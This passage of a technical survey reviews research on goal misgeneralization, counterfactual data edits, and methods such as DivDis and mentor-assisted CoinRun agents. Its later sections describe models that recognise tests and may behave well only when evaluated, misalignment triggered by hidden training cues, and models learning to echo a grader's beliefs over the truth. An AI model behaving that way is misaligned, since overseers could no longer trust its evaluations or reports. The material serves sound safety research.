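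The paper doesn't report each predictor's accuracy, but the accuracies follow from the same assumptions. The table gives them for three kinds of test.

| Training data | Proxy works as in training | Proxy is noise | Proxy is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| With edits to one of four robust features | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| With edits to two of four | 76% | 76% | 76% |
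| With edits to all four | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Joshi and He's comparison corresponds to the middle column. The last column is like a test made up entirely of distinguishing situations, where even edits to a single feature are much better than none. In this model, incomplete edits protect against the proxy but reduce ordinary accuracy. BERT showed a similar trade-off when Kaushik and colleagues trained it on edited sentence pairs.

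### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

To see whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the sentence-pair edits from Kaushik's team by type. Each edit swapped one word for another of the same part of speech, replaced a short phrase, inserted words, deleted words, changed a number or changed a negation. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, all of one type. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each column of the table is a test on one type of edit.

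| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

The model trained on insertions got 79.3% of insertions right but only 55.0% of negations, 14 points below the baseline. The negation gap is uncertain because the test had only 80 examples, but the model also fell 7 points below the baseline on word swaps, which had 406. It beat the baseline on deletions, presumably because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements carried over best to other kinds of edits. Joshi and He attribute this to the category being broad, since replacing a phrase often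 includes swapping a word.

The harm depended on how much of the data was edited. When the researchers used 7,000 examples, 10% of them edited, the model trained on insertions matched the baseline on negations, at 77.3%, but its advantage on insertions shrank from more than 4 points to less than 1. The unedited pairs apparently kept the model from concentrating on one kind of edit, which also limited what it gained from the edits.

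Training on one kind of edit carried over better to other kinds in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where researchers replaced 683 of 9,427 training questions with edited ones. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%, and on replaced phrases from 69.0% to 80.8%. Training on negations raised accuracy on negations by 10 points but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on word swaps and replaced phrases. So models can learn more from edits than the edited feature alone. Training on word swaps may have helped more broadly because a swap can change almost any part of a question's meaning, while adding or removing "not" is nearly the same operation every time.

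### Text that nobody edited

Users mostly write ordinary text, so the more important test is whether edited data helps with unedited examples from new sources. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three datasets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik's team, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs alone. They tested each model on MNLI, whose sentences come from a wider range of sources.

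Training on the edited set worked better than training on its 1,700 originals, but no better than training on an equally large set of ordinary pairs. The model evidently learned about as much from the edited examples as it would have from any others. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because each edited pair repeated most of an earlier one.

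Edited film reviews had helped models classify reviews from other sites, so the negative result doesn't apply to every task. The linear model suggests why the tasks might differ. A review's verdict depends mostly on the opinions in it, so editors who reverse those opinions change much of the relevant signal. Whether one sentence implies another can depend on numbers, negation, word order or knowledge of the world, and a small edit changes only one of these.

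Joshi and He found further support for this explanation. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples, started with insertions alone, and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew, even though each type had fewer examples. Adding more data of the same kind didn't have this effect. The full edited set helped on MNLI only up to about 2,000 examples, after which an equal number of ordinary pairs did better. On BoolQ, larger amounts of edited data worsened performance on questions from another dataset.

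Stronger pretraining also reduced the value of edits. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited pairs and 59.7% after training on ordinary ones. RoBERTa, which has more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited pairs and 73.8% with ordinary ones. A better pretrained model may learn from the occasional exceptions in ordinary data, as it did with word overlap, and so gain less from edits that concentrate on a few features.

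### Proxies that editors add

The cancellation argument applies only to words that editors leave alone, not to words they add. The easiest way to make a sentence false is often to insert "not". Hypotheses with a negation word were already mostly false in the original SNLI pairs, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased the proportion. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses the same data, counts four edited versions of every original pair, so editors' habits shape four fifths of the training set and can have a large influence.

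Models trained on edited pairs relied more on negation than models trained on ordinary pairs. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the answer. On the test cases that were not contradictions, the model trained on edited pairs scored 49.6%, and the one trained on ordinary pairs scored 57.5%. On natural MNLI pairs that contained a negation but no contradiction, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%. Huang and colleagues saw the same weakness in their experiment, where adding 6,600 edited pairs to the 1,700 originals made the model less robust to this proxy.

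Joshi and He also found that the edits strengthened the link between word overlap and implication. Among pairs in which the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, a larger share were implications after editing. Editors can turn a false hypothesis into a true one by copying words from the premise. The effect on the models' behavior is unclear because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the relevant test, too low for a comparison.

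### Whether edits are cheaper than new examples

If models learn about as much from edited examples as from ordinary ones, edits could still be worth making if they cost less. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) studied this with BoolQ. Crowd workers flipped the answers to questions by adding or removing at most four terms, and other workers checked the results. This process turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000. A RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ lost 15% of its accuracy on the changed questions, which people found no harder than the originals.

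If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r, a question with three edited versions costs 1 + 3r. A budget of 1,500 units covers 1,500 new questions. Spent on groups of one new question and three edits, the same budget covers 3,000 questions (750 groups) if r = 1/3, about 2,140 if r = 0.6, and 1,500 if r = 1.

Khashabi and colleagues found that groups of related questions were better value than separate new questions when r, the price of an edited question divided by the price of a new one, was 0.6 or less. At 0.6, models trained on the groups were 9% more robust to small changes and did 4.5% better on questions from another dataset. When r was 1, the two kinds of training data were about equally good on two of the three tests. The researchers put their own r at 0.33, based on the $0.20 they paid for each edited question and their guess that a new one would cost $0.60.

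Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured the time directly and found that editing saved none. Their 19 professional annotators read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that was true, one that was false and one that could be either. Some started with empty boxes, and others with the premise or a similar sentence to edit. All took three to four minutes per prompt. Huang and colleagues cite this result when they conclude that paying crowd workers for edits has no obvious value.

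However, the two studies timed different work. Khashabi's workers received a finished question and had to flip its answer, which might take only a one-word change. Bowman's annotators turned a sentence from Wikipedia into three new hypotheses. They had less to type but still had to think of each hypothesis. Bowman's result therefore doesn't show that r is close to 1 for Khashabi's task.

The pre-filled boxes also had the opposite effect on negation from the earlier edits. Bowman and colleagues report that editing the premise largely eliminated the association between negation and contradiction. The annotators wrote all three kinds of hypothesis from the same text, and regular feedback discouraged them from repeating patterns, so careful instructions may prevent some of the proxies that editors add. But the data was no more useful than ordinary data in preparing models for eight other language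 tasks.

Cost matters less when ordinary collection would never produce a distinguishing example. In CoinRun, one edited level is more useful than any number of new ones. Khashabi and colleagues make the related point that when real examples are scarce, editing them may be the only way to get more. The SNLI and BoolQ comparisons used data that already contained many exceptions to the known proxies, so ordinary examples had a better chance there than they would have had in CoinRun.

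### More varied edits

If editors change too few features, an obvious remedy is to make them change more. To do this, *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) first searches several million pieces of text for passages that resemble an example but have the opposite answer. It then gives GPT-3 the content words from these passages and asks it to use them in a small edit that flips the example's answer.

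One hypothesis was that the speaker's taxes were $135. GPT-3 alone added "not". When the search was added, it found a sentence about someone's sister who had spent over $2,000 on a computer, and GPT-3 used words from that sentence to write that the taxes were probably over $135. Across the dataset, GPT-3 alone made 1,400 edits involving negation, while GPT-3 with the search made 691.

Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 edited pairs to MNLI, increasing its size by 3%, and trained DeBERTa on the result. The model's accuracy on HANS, the test where word overlap is misleading, rose from 68.2% to 72.6%. Edits by GPT-3 alone lowered accuracy to 64.4%, which fits Joshi and He's finding that repetitive edits can do harm. About 40% of the system's edits had the wrong label in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The data still helped, which suggests that variety mattered a great deal, though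 the errors presumably limited the gain.

For movie reviews, whether CORE's edits or human edits worked better depended on the test. Training on CORE's edits led to 90.8% accuracy on reviews from another collection, compared with 88.2% for human edits. On expert-written contrast sets, human edits did better, with 86.7% accuracy compared with 84.6%. The model may have done better on text that resembled the edits it was trained on.

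Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, remove people from the process. They train a classifier on the original data and find the words its output is most sensitive to. They then blank out those words and have another model, T5, fill the gaps to fit a different answer. T5 tends to put the original words back, so training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to an original word when asked for a new answer. With the penalty, the share of texts whose answer actually changed rose from 42% to 69%. Finally, they use the classifier to discard any text whose answer it marks as wrong.

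On six natural language inference tests outside the training data, AutoCAD raised BERT's average accuracy from 60.4% to 68.4%, while human edits raised it to 65.4%. For RoBERTa-large, AutoCAD raised the average from 75.1% to 78.3%, almost the same as the 78.1% with human edits. The comparison somewhat favors AutoCAD because it could edit all 20,000 training pairs, while the human edits covered only some of them. But that wider coverage is also a practical advantage of an automatic method.

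AutoCAD's weakness is that it relies on a classifier both to identify which words matter and to check whether an edit has succeeded. This gives up the main advantage of human editors, who know what the intended feature is. Wen and colleagues recognize that the classifier may have learned proxies from the original data, so they edit only examples it classifies correctly. This helps when the proxy sometimes fails, but if it never fails, the classifier gets every example right and the filter removes nothing. A CoinRun version that relied on the trained critic would identify the end wall as the important part of the level, remove it, and label the result worthless even though the coin was still there.

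Edits might also be too small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) keep only the main things a film review mentions and let a language model tuned to the opposite sentiment write the rest. One customer complained about having to rent a Dreamcast to play a game, but couldn't wait to buy the game for another console. An earlier automatic method changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" and left the verdict positive. The new method had the customer say that they couldn't recommend the game.

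The table compares RoBERTa's accuracy with 2,203 edits from each source. The first two tests use reviews that people edited, and the other two use ordinary text.

| Source of edits | Crowd-edited reviews | Expert contrast sets | Amazon reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 86.9% | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| Automatic, small (first method) | 91.9% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| Automatic, small (second method) | 94.2% | 89.4% | 91.0% | 77.6% |
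| Automatic, larger | 94.8% | 90.0% | 91.9% | 78.7% |
| Human, small | 96.1% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

Larger automatic edits worked better than small ones made by either method, but the gains on ordinary text were at most about two points. Human edits did better still on edited reviews and tweets, and equally well on Amazon reviews. When Howard and colleagues stopped requiring the edited text to mention the same things as the original, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary film reviews, so a new review with the opposite verdict was less useful than an edited one. They conclude that the best edits are looser than a minimal pair but still recognizably versions of the original. Only about half of the sampled texts from one version of the method had changed sentiment, so better labels might improve the results further.

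### When the proxy is known

Incomplete edits are a problem when editors have to change the intended feature, because it has many parts and they may miss some. If they know the proxy, they can change that instead and leave the intended feature as it is. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies this to medical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a classifier can learn to infer the diagnosis from a caregiver's writing style. The classifier then fails at another hospital, where other people write the notes.

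The remedy is to generate the note that each of the other caregivers would have written about the same patient. Each generated note forms an invariance pair with the original, because the diagnosis stays the same. But a language model told only to imitate a caregiver's style may also change the medical facts. If that caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may invent a high reading for a patient who doesn't have one.

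To avoid this, Feder and colleagues compare similar patients. Suppose patients i and j had the same first caregiver, similar medication and similar test results, but caregiver c wrote the final note for j. Working with numerical representations of the notes, they estimate c's version of i's final note as

x_i(c) = x_i,pre + (x_j − x_j,pre)

where "pre" marks an earlier note from the same hospital stay. The difference in brackets is the change from j's earlier note to the one that c wrote, and the method assumes that i's note would have changed in the same way.

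At a hospital that was not in the training data, this raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. In a second experiment, the researchers selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food was correlated with the overall rating. A language model then rewrote each review in the style of similar reviews that differed from it in whether they mentioned food. On reviews without that correlation, accuracy was 64% with ordinary training and 75% with the rewrites. Adding examples that a language model generated without matching lowered accuracy from 64% to 62%, so the benefit came from varying whether the reviews mentioned food.

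Feder and colleagues' method can't fill in a combination of caregiver and diagnosis that is missing from the data. The matching includes the diagnosis, so if every patient a caregiver saw had the condition, there would be no match for estimating how that caregiver would write about a healthy patient. The method also depends on records that capture whatever else influences a note. It avoids the main difficulty with contrast pairs, but somebody has to know which attribute is the proxy and have data about it.

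### Results with newer language models

The models in these experiments are several years old. Later language models can write far better edits, but it is still unclear how widely models generalize from them, since Crome's reward models remained fragile even after training on such edits. Gupta and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart to Joshi and He's experiment, with the position of a suggestion in place of the type of edit, and most of the benefit was limited to the position used in training. Two other experiments found much broader generalization. In SIGMA, training on single questions also improved an email agent's actions, and in the work of Gautam and colleagues, training on facts about one person generalized to dozens of other figures. SIGMA's training set covered thousands of varied situations, which may help explain its result, but the experiment with personal facts varied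 very little and still generalized. There is as yet no reliable way to predict from the training pairs alone how far a model will generalize.

### Why scores on pairs can mislead

Researchers often use minimal pairs to measure whether such training has worked, but this method has a problem when the model generates text. The usual test gives a model two finished sentences and checks which one it assigns a higher probability. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, point out that a model in use instead writes one word at a time, continuing from its own earlier words, which may be quite unlike the test sentences.

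They studied systems that translate English into German. For a translation Y of a source sentence X, the score is the average log-probability of its words:

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) Σ log p(y_i | X, earlier words of Y)

The researchers deliberately tested for two errors that these systems almost never make: replacing a noun with *Ding* (German for "thing") and using the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. A trustworthy test should have shown almost no failures. But on pairs built from human translations, small systems trained to imitate larger ones preferred the version with *Ding* in 5.3% of cases and the wrong genitive in 8.8%.

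Vamvas and Sennrich then rebuilt the pairs from machine translations, which are closer to the systems' own output. The failure rates fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. The choice of text also mattered for errors that translation systems actually make. When the wrong version dropped a negative prefix ("expectedly" for "unexpectedly"), the small systems chose correctly in 78.3% of the human pairs and 93.9% of the machine pairs.

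These are false alarms, in which a model fails the test but behaves well in use. The same gap could also allow the opposite error, where a model passes the test and then misbehaves, though the experiments don't show this. A model might score the right one of two human-written sentences higher and still produce text that leads to a situation neither sentence resembles. Reward models have a version of this problem, because developers test them on fixed pairs of answers and then use them to score whatever another model learns to write. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend using pairs built from machine-generated text to predict how a model will behave in use, and keeping human-written pairs for testing how it handles text it would be unlikely to produce.

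## What contrast can do when nobody knows the proxy

A team that has never thought about where its coins are will not think of moving them. Contrast pairs or a search for high-regret levels can still stop an agent from always running to the right. But the people editing the pairs must know the intended goal, and the search needs levels where that goal and the proxy differ, with a correct reward in those levels.

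Designers who don't know the proxy may still be able to create a situation that would expose it, without knowing which situation that is. Alternatively, every situation they can create may share the feature that the model relies on. Or the proxy may be the judgement of whoever supplies the labels, in which case the labels are wrong exactly where that judgement differs from the intended goal.

### Inferring a goal from several environments

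Designers can look for a revealing situation, if one is within reach, by watching an agent in several environments. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior, but infinitely many reward functions may fit the behavior seen in a single environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how much of this ambiguity disappears when the observer can choose new environments.

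Some ambiguity about an agent's reward remains however much of its behavior we observe. If every state brought the same reward, any behavior would be optimal, so no observation can rule out a constant reward. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, also leaves behavior unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and consider it superficial, because rescaled rewards are the same incentives in different units.

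The rest is *experimental unidentifiability*, which arises when two different goals lead to the same behavior in the environments observed so far. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x brings a reward, or a second square, y, brings a smaller one and lies on a shortest path to x. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, then y is rewarding too, and the distances indicate how the two rewards compare.

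An experimenter who can connect the states in any way needs very few experiments. The first experiments are a knockout tournament to find the state with the highest reward. The experimenter pairs the states, and the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment can test every pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the state with the lowest reward.

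For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Suppose the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1, and the current state is worth 0.3. The agent accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but refuses one with a 25% chance, so the current state's value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further experiment halves the range for every state at once. With 100 states and a permitted error of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 21 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

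Real experimenters have much less freedom. For those who can only choose from a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh propose tracking all the reward functions that still fit and always choosing the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most. They prove that this rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

They tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the experimenter could only build walls. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no new information.

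An agent still needs varied tasks when a human cooperates with it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a single task leaves the reward ambiguous, even when a human acts alongside the agent to resolve its uncertainty.

The same reasoning could help a system infer what its designers want, or help designers find out what a trained agent pursues. The permeable wall experiment in CoinRun is an example of the second use. But the guarantees assume that the agent acts optimally, which trained networks rarely do, and that its reward depends only on the states in the experimenter's list. If an agent pursued a wall texture that the list left out, the experimenter would attribute its behavior to something else.

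### Training several candidates and asking which is right

Testing an agent after training shows which goal it happened to learn. Another approach is to train several candidates and then choose among them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for classifiers with a method called DivDis.

Suppose every cow in the labeled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. DivDis trains one network with two outputs, or heads, and both must label these photographs correctly. It also uses unlabeled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work, which include some cows on sand. On these, training makes the two heads' predictions, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, as independent as possible by minimizing their mutual information:

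Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂))]

This is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the new photographs would still depend on the same feature. If the method works, one head judges by the animal and the other by the background. A person then labels the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the more accurate head becomes the classifier. A single labeled photograph, such as one of a cow in a desert, can be enough to choose between them.

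In one test by Lee and colleagues, the labeled photographs showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two independently trained networks together scored 34.8% on the same measure, and using extra labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. Lee and colleagues also found that DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

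DivDis still needs situations that distinguish the intended feature from its proxies, but they can be unlabeled, and nobody has to say what distinguishes them. If the unlabeled cows all stood on grass too, a head that classified by animal and one that classified by background would agree on every photograph, so training would push one of them towards some other feature. When many proxies fit, both heads may also miss the intended feature. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, DivDis scored only 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them.

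Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach in *CoinRun*, on the original goal misgeneralization problem. Their agent, ACE, first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. It mostly moved right, and it recorded the first 50 steps of each level. From these recordings, the algorithm derived two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end.

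A person could then look at a high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the one that showed the right goal. This one-bit answer was the only human feedback about the new levels. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
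| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

Even without the human answer, pursuing both candidates was better than ordinary training. But ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't give a score for an agent trained on the true reward in such levels, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to a lack of skill. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others can't easily check how it found the right two candidates among the many that fit. ACE was also given levels in which the coin had moved, although nobody told it that position was the proxy.

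### Asking for help

An agent might also notice that a situation is unfamiliar and ask what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 1,000 CoinRun levels with moved coins. The agent had trained only on ordinary levels. When it asked for help, a second agent trained with moved coins chose its next action.

In the first experiments, the agent asked for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next action. Five measures of uncertainty worked about equally well, and all improved its results even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and seldom when it reached the coin. Asking at the wall is too late if the mistake has already done harm.

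The researchers then used an anomaly detector, which compares each new observation with those from training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation than on the screen image. Even then, it did only about as well as asking for help at random moments, which did significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had gone past the coin.

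To find out why the detector missed such an obvious change, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The helper given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. The researchers suggest that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin.

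That may be too strong for CoinRun agents in general, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have if they couldn't see it. But if the representation contains little information about the coin, the agent's uncertainty can't depend much on the coin either. An agent that has learned a proxy may therefore be bad at detecting when the proxy fails. Methods that derive their candidates from the raw input, while the network can still learn new features, should have a better chance.

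### When every training situation shares the cue

All these methods need at least one available situation where the proxy and the goal differ. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show what can happen without one. They gave a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, multiple-choice questions that began with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions were the same under both labels.

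Before the main training, they fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts in which it played one of two characters.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses to answer |
| Bob | Refuses to answer | Answers correctly |

The model learned to respond as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Under label B, it fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the same questions under the other label, so it hadn't lost the ability.

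Barzdukas and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ, which depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ:

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ)

If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ in training, and the whole mixture earns r̄, then gradient ascent changes its score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

With label A, Alice earns more than the average and Bob earns nothing, so Alice's weight approaches 1. How either character behaves under label B doesn't affect the calculation. No number of varied questions would have helped, because the label was always A.

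Adding a good policy to the mixture might not have been enough either. A third character, Carol, who answered correctly under both labels, would earn exactly as much as Alice under label A. The researchers prove that when two policies share the highest reward, the one with the larger starting weight extends its lead. Training on label A would therefore favor Carol over Alice only if the model were already more likely to respond as Carol.

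The researchers built much of this result into the experiment. They chose the labels, wrote the two characters, taught the model to refuse, and included no character like Carol. An ordinary model trained on the same questions would presumably answer them under either label. The experiment shows that successful training can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but not how often real models contain such policies. The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

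A larger version had six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered under a different set of three labels. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three. Training on several kinds of task did not prevent this drop, because the characters differed in which kinds they would answer.

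Another version is closer to a real problem for developers, who can't train on tasks from the future. The labels were years, and three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. At first the model mostly played the 2024 character. Training on questions labeled 2025 made the 2025 character the most common, and further training on 2026 did the same for the 2026 character. Accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout, but this outcome too was built in, because no character answered questions from that year. If such failures turn out to be likely in practice, the researchers suggest removing clues about the date from prompts so that a model has less to condition on.

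### Tests as a cue

Signs of a test could play the same role as label A. Developers reward good behavior in training environments and check for it in evaluations. If a model can detect both, "behave well" and "behave well when this looks like a test" lead to the same actions and scores in both. Varying the tasks in these tests doesn't separate the two rules.

Current models do think about how they are tested and graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. The system card also warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in every setting.

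A model that can recognize tests could behave well only during them, so its good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Recognizing a test is not misbehavior, though, and the model may behave equally well everywhere. To rule out a difference in behavior, developers would need the same task in two versions, one that the model takes for a test and one that it takes for real use. They can make tests more realistic or train on recorded tasks from real use, but both become harder as models get better at noticing the remaining differences.

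Behavior can also become tied to a cue without anyone intending it. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three remedies. With each one, models looked well behaved on the usual test questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

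One remedy is to mix the bad data with good data. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The researchers then tested GPT-4o on matched pairs of questions. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the user asked how to make a quick buck, none were misaligned, but 4.3% were when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

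The effect was stronger with insecure code. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the usual test. A second remedy, further training on good chat examples, also left some misbehavior on code-related prompts, even after 10,000 examples.

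In both mixtures, the good examples lacked the cue. No harmless recipe contained fish, and the ordinary chat looked nothing like the coding tasks. The model could therefore fit all the data by behaving badly only when the cue was present. Harmless fish recipes would be the obvious examples to add, but a developer would first have to know that fish was the cue. Dubiński and colleagues found the cues because they knew what the bad data looked like, which a developer with a few unnoticed bad examples among millions of good ones wouldn't know.

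The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behavior, then removes it afterwards. This is meant to make the model attribute the behavior to the instruction and not repeat it without one. It worked on the usual questions, but prompts that resembled the instruction brought the misbehavior back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

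*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the instruction used in inoculation prompting with a small set of added weights that already produce the bad behavior. These weights stay fixed while a second set learns the task, and developers then discard the first set. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also preserved less of the behavior developers wanted. Riché and colleagues found no version that was best on every measure. The method also requires developers to know which bad behavior to train into the first set of weights.

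### When the grader is the proxy

In CoinRun, an agent that reaches a moved coin earns the correct reward, so adding levels with moved coins to training would teach it to pursue the coin. Adding such cases doesn't work as reliably when a fallible person or model judges success. A model can then learn to say what its grader believes instead of what is true. These differ only when the grader is wrong, and in those cases the grader would reward the wrong answer.

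The case where nobody knows the proxy is the main application of a result by Friedl, Ward and their co-authors. The result concerns *goal-environment ambiguity*, in which the same policies are optimal for two goals throughout training. Their proof considers an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere. This agent is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so a method that may return any optimal agent may return this one. The agent then competently pursues the wrong goal where the two goals diverge.

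Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that judges whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. "Be truthful" rewards a correct judgment, while "say what the grader believes" rewards one that matches the engineer's.

| Program | Engineer's verdict | Truthful answer | Answer that matches the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious bug | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
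| Has a subtle bug that the engineer misses | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

Only the last row separates the two goals. Without that row, both goals fit the training data perfectly. If the data include it with the engineer's label, the truthful answer loses reward.

The paper has a theorem for each possibility. The first concerns graders whose mistakes the model can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 2% of the training programs, always because of the same kind of bug. A model that answers truthfully matches 98% of the labels, and one that predicts the engineer's labels matches all of them. Under the theorem's assumptions, every model that is optimal in training predicts the grader's labels. Random mistakes are less harmful, because the model can't predict them and may still do best by answering truthfully.

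The second theorem concerns graders who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In the example, the developers might remove the 2% of programs that the engineer misjudged. Both models now match every label, so training may return either. Removing the errors eliminates the reward for copying the grader, but it doesn't reward telling the truth when the grader would be wrong.

A contrast pair can reward a model for judging whether code is correct, rather than for predicting what an engineer would say, if somebody knows about the engineer's error. For example, a colleague could take a working program, insert a bug that the engineer is known to miss, and label the altered version incorrect. The engineer would call both versions correct, so a model that predicts the engineer gets the altered version wrong. But because the label comes from the colleague, the pair doesn't separate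 the truth from what the colleague knows, and nobody can build such a pair for a bug that everyone involved would miss.

Reward models have the same weakness, because they learn from the preferences of people or other models. Crome can reduce the reward for length because the language model that writes its edits can usually identify the worse of two answers. If that model and the human raters both rate the same false claim as true, the edited pairs will train the reward model to favor the claim too.

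Keeping several hypotheses would help only partly. In principle, a method like DivDis could train one head to report the truth and another to predict the engineer's judgment. The heads would disagree about programs with subtle bugs, but if the engineer labeled those programs in the usual way, the labels would favor the second head. The disagreements would still show which programs to examine more closely. An engineer who spends a day on one of them may find the bug and can then use it in a contrast pair. Asking for help has the same limit, because the answer depends on what the helper knows.

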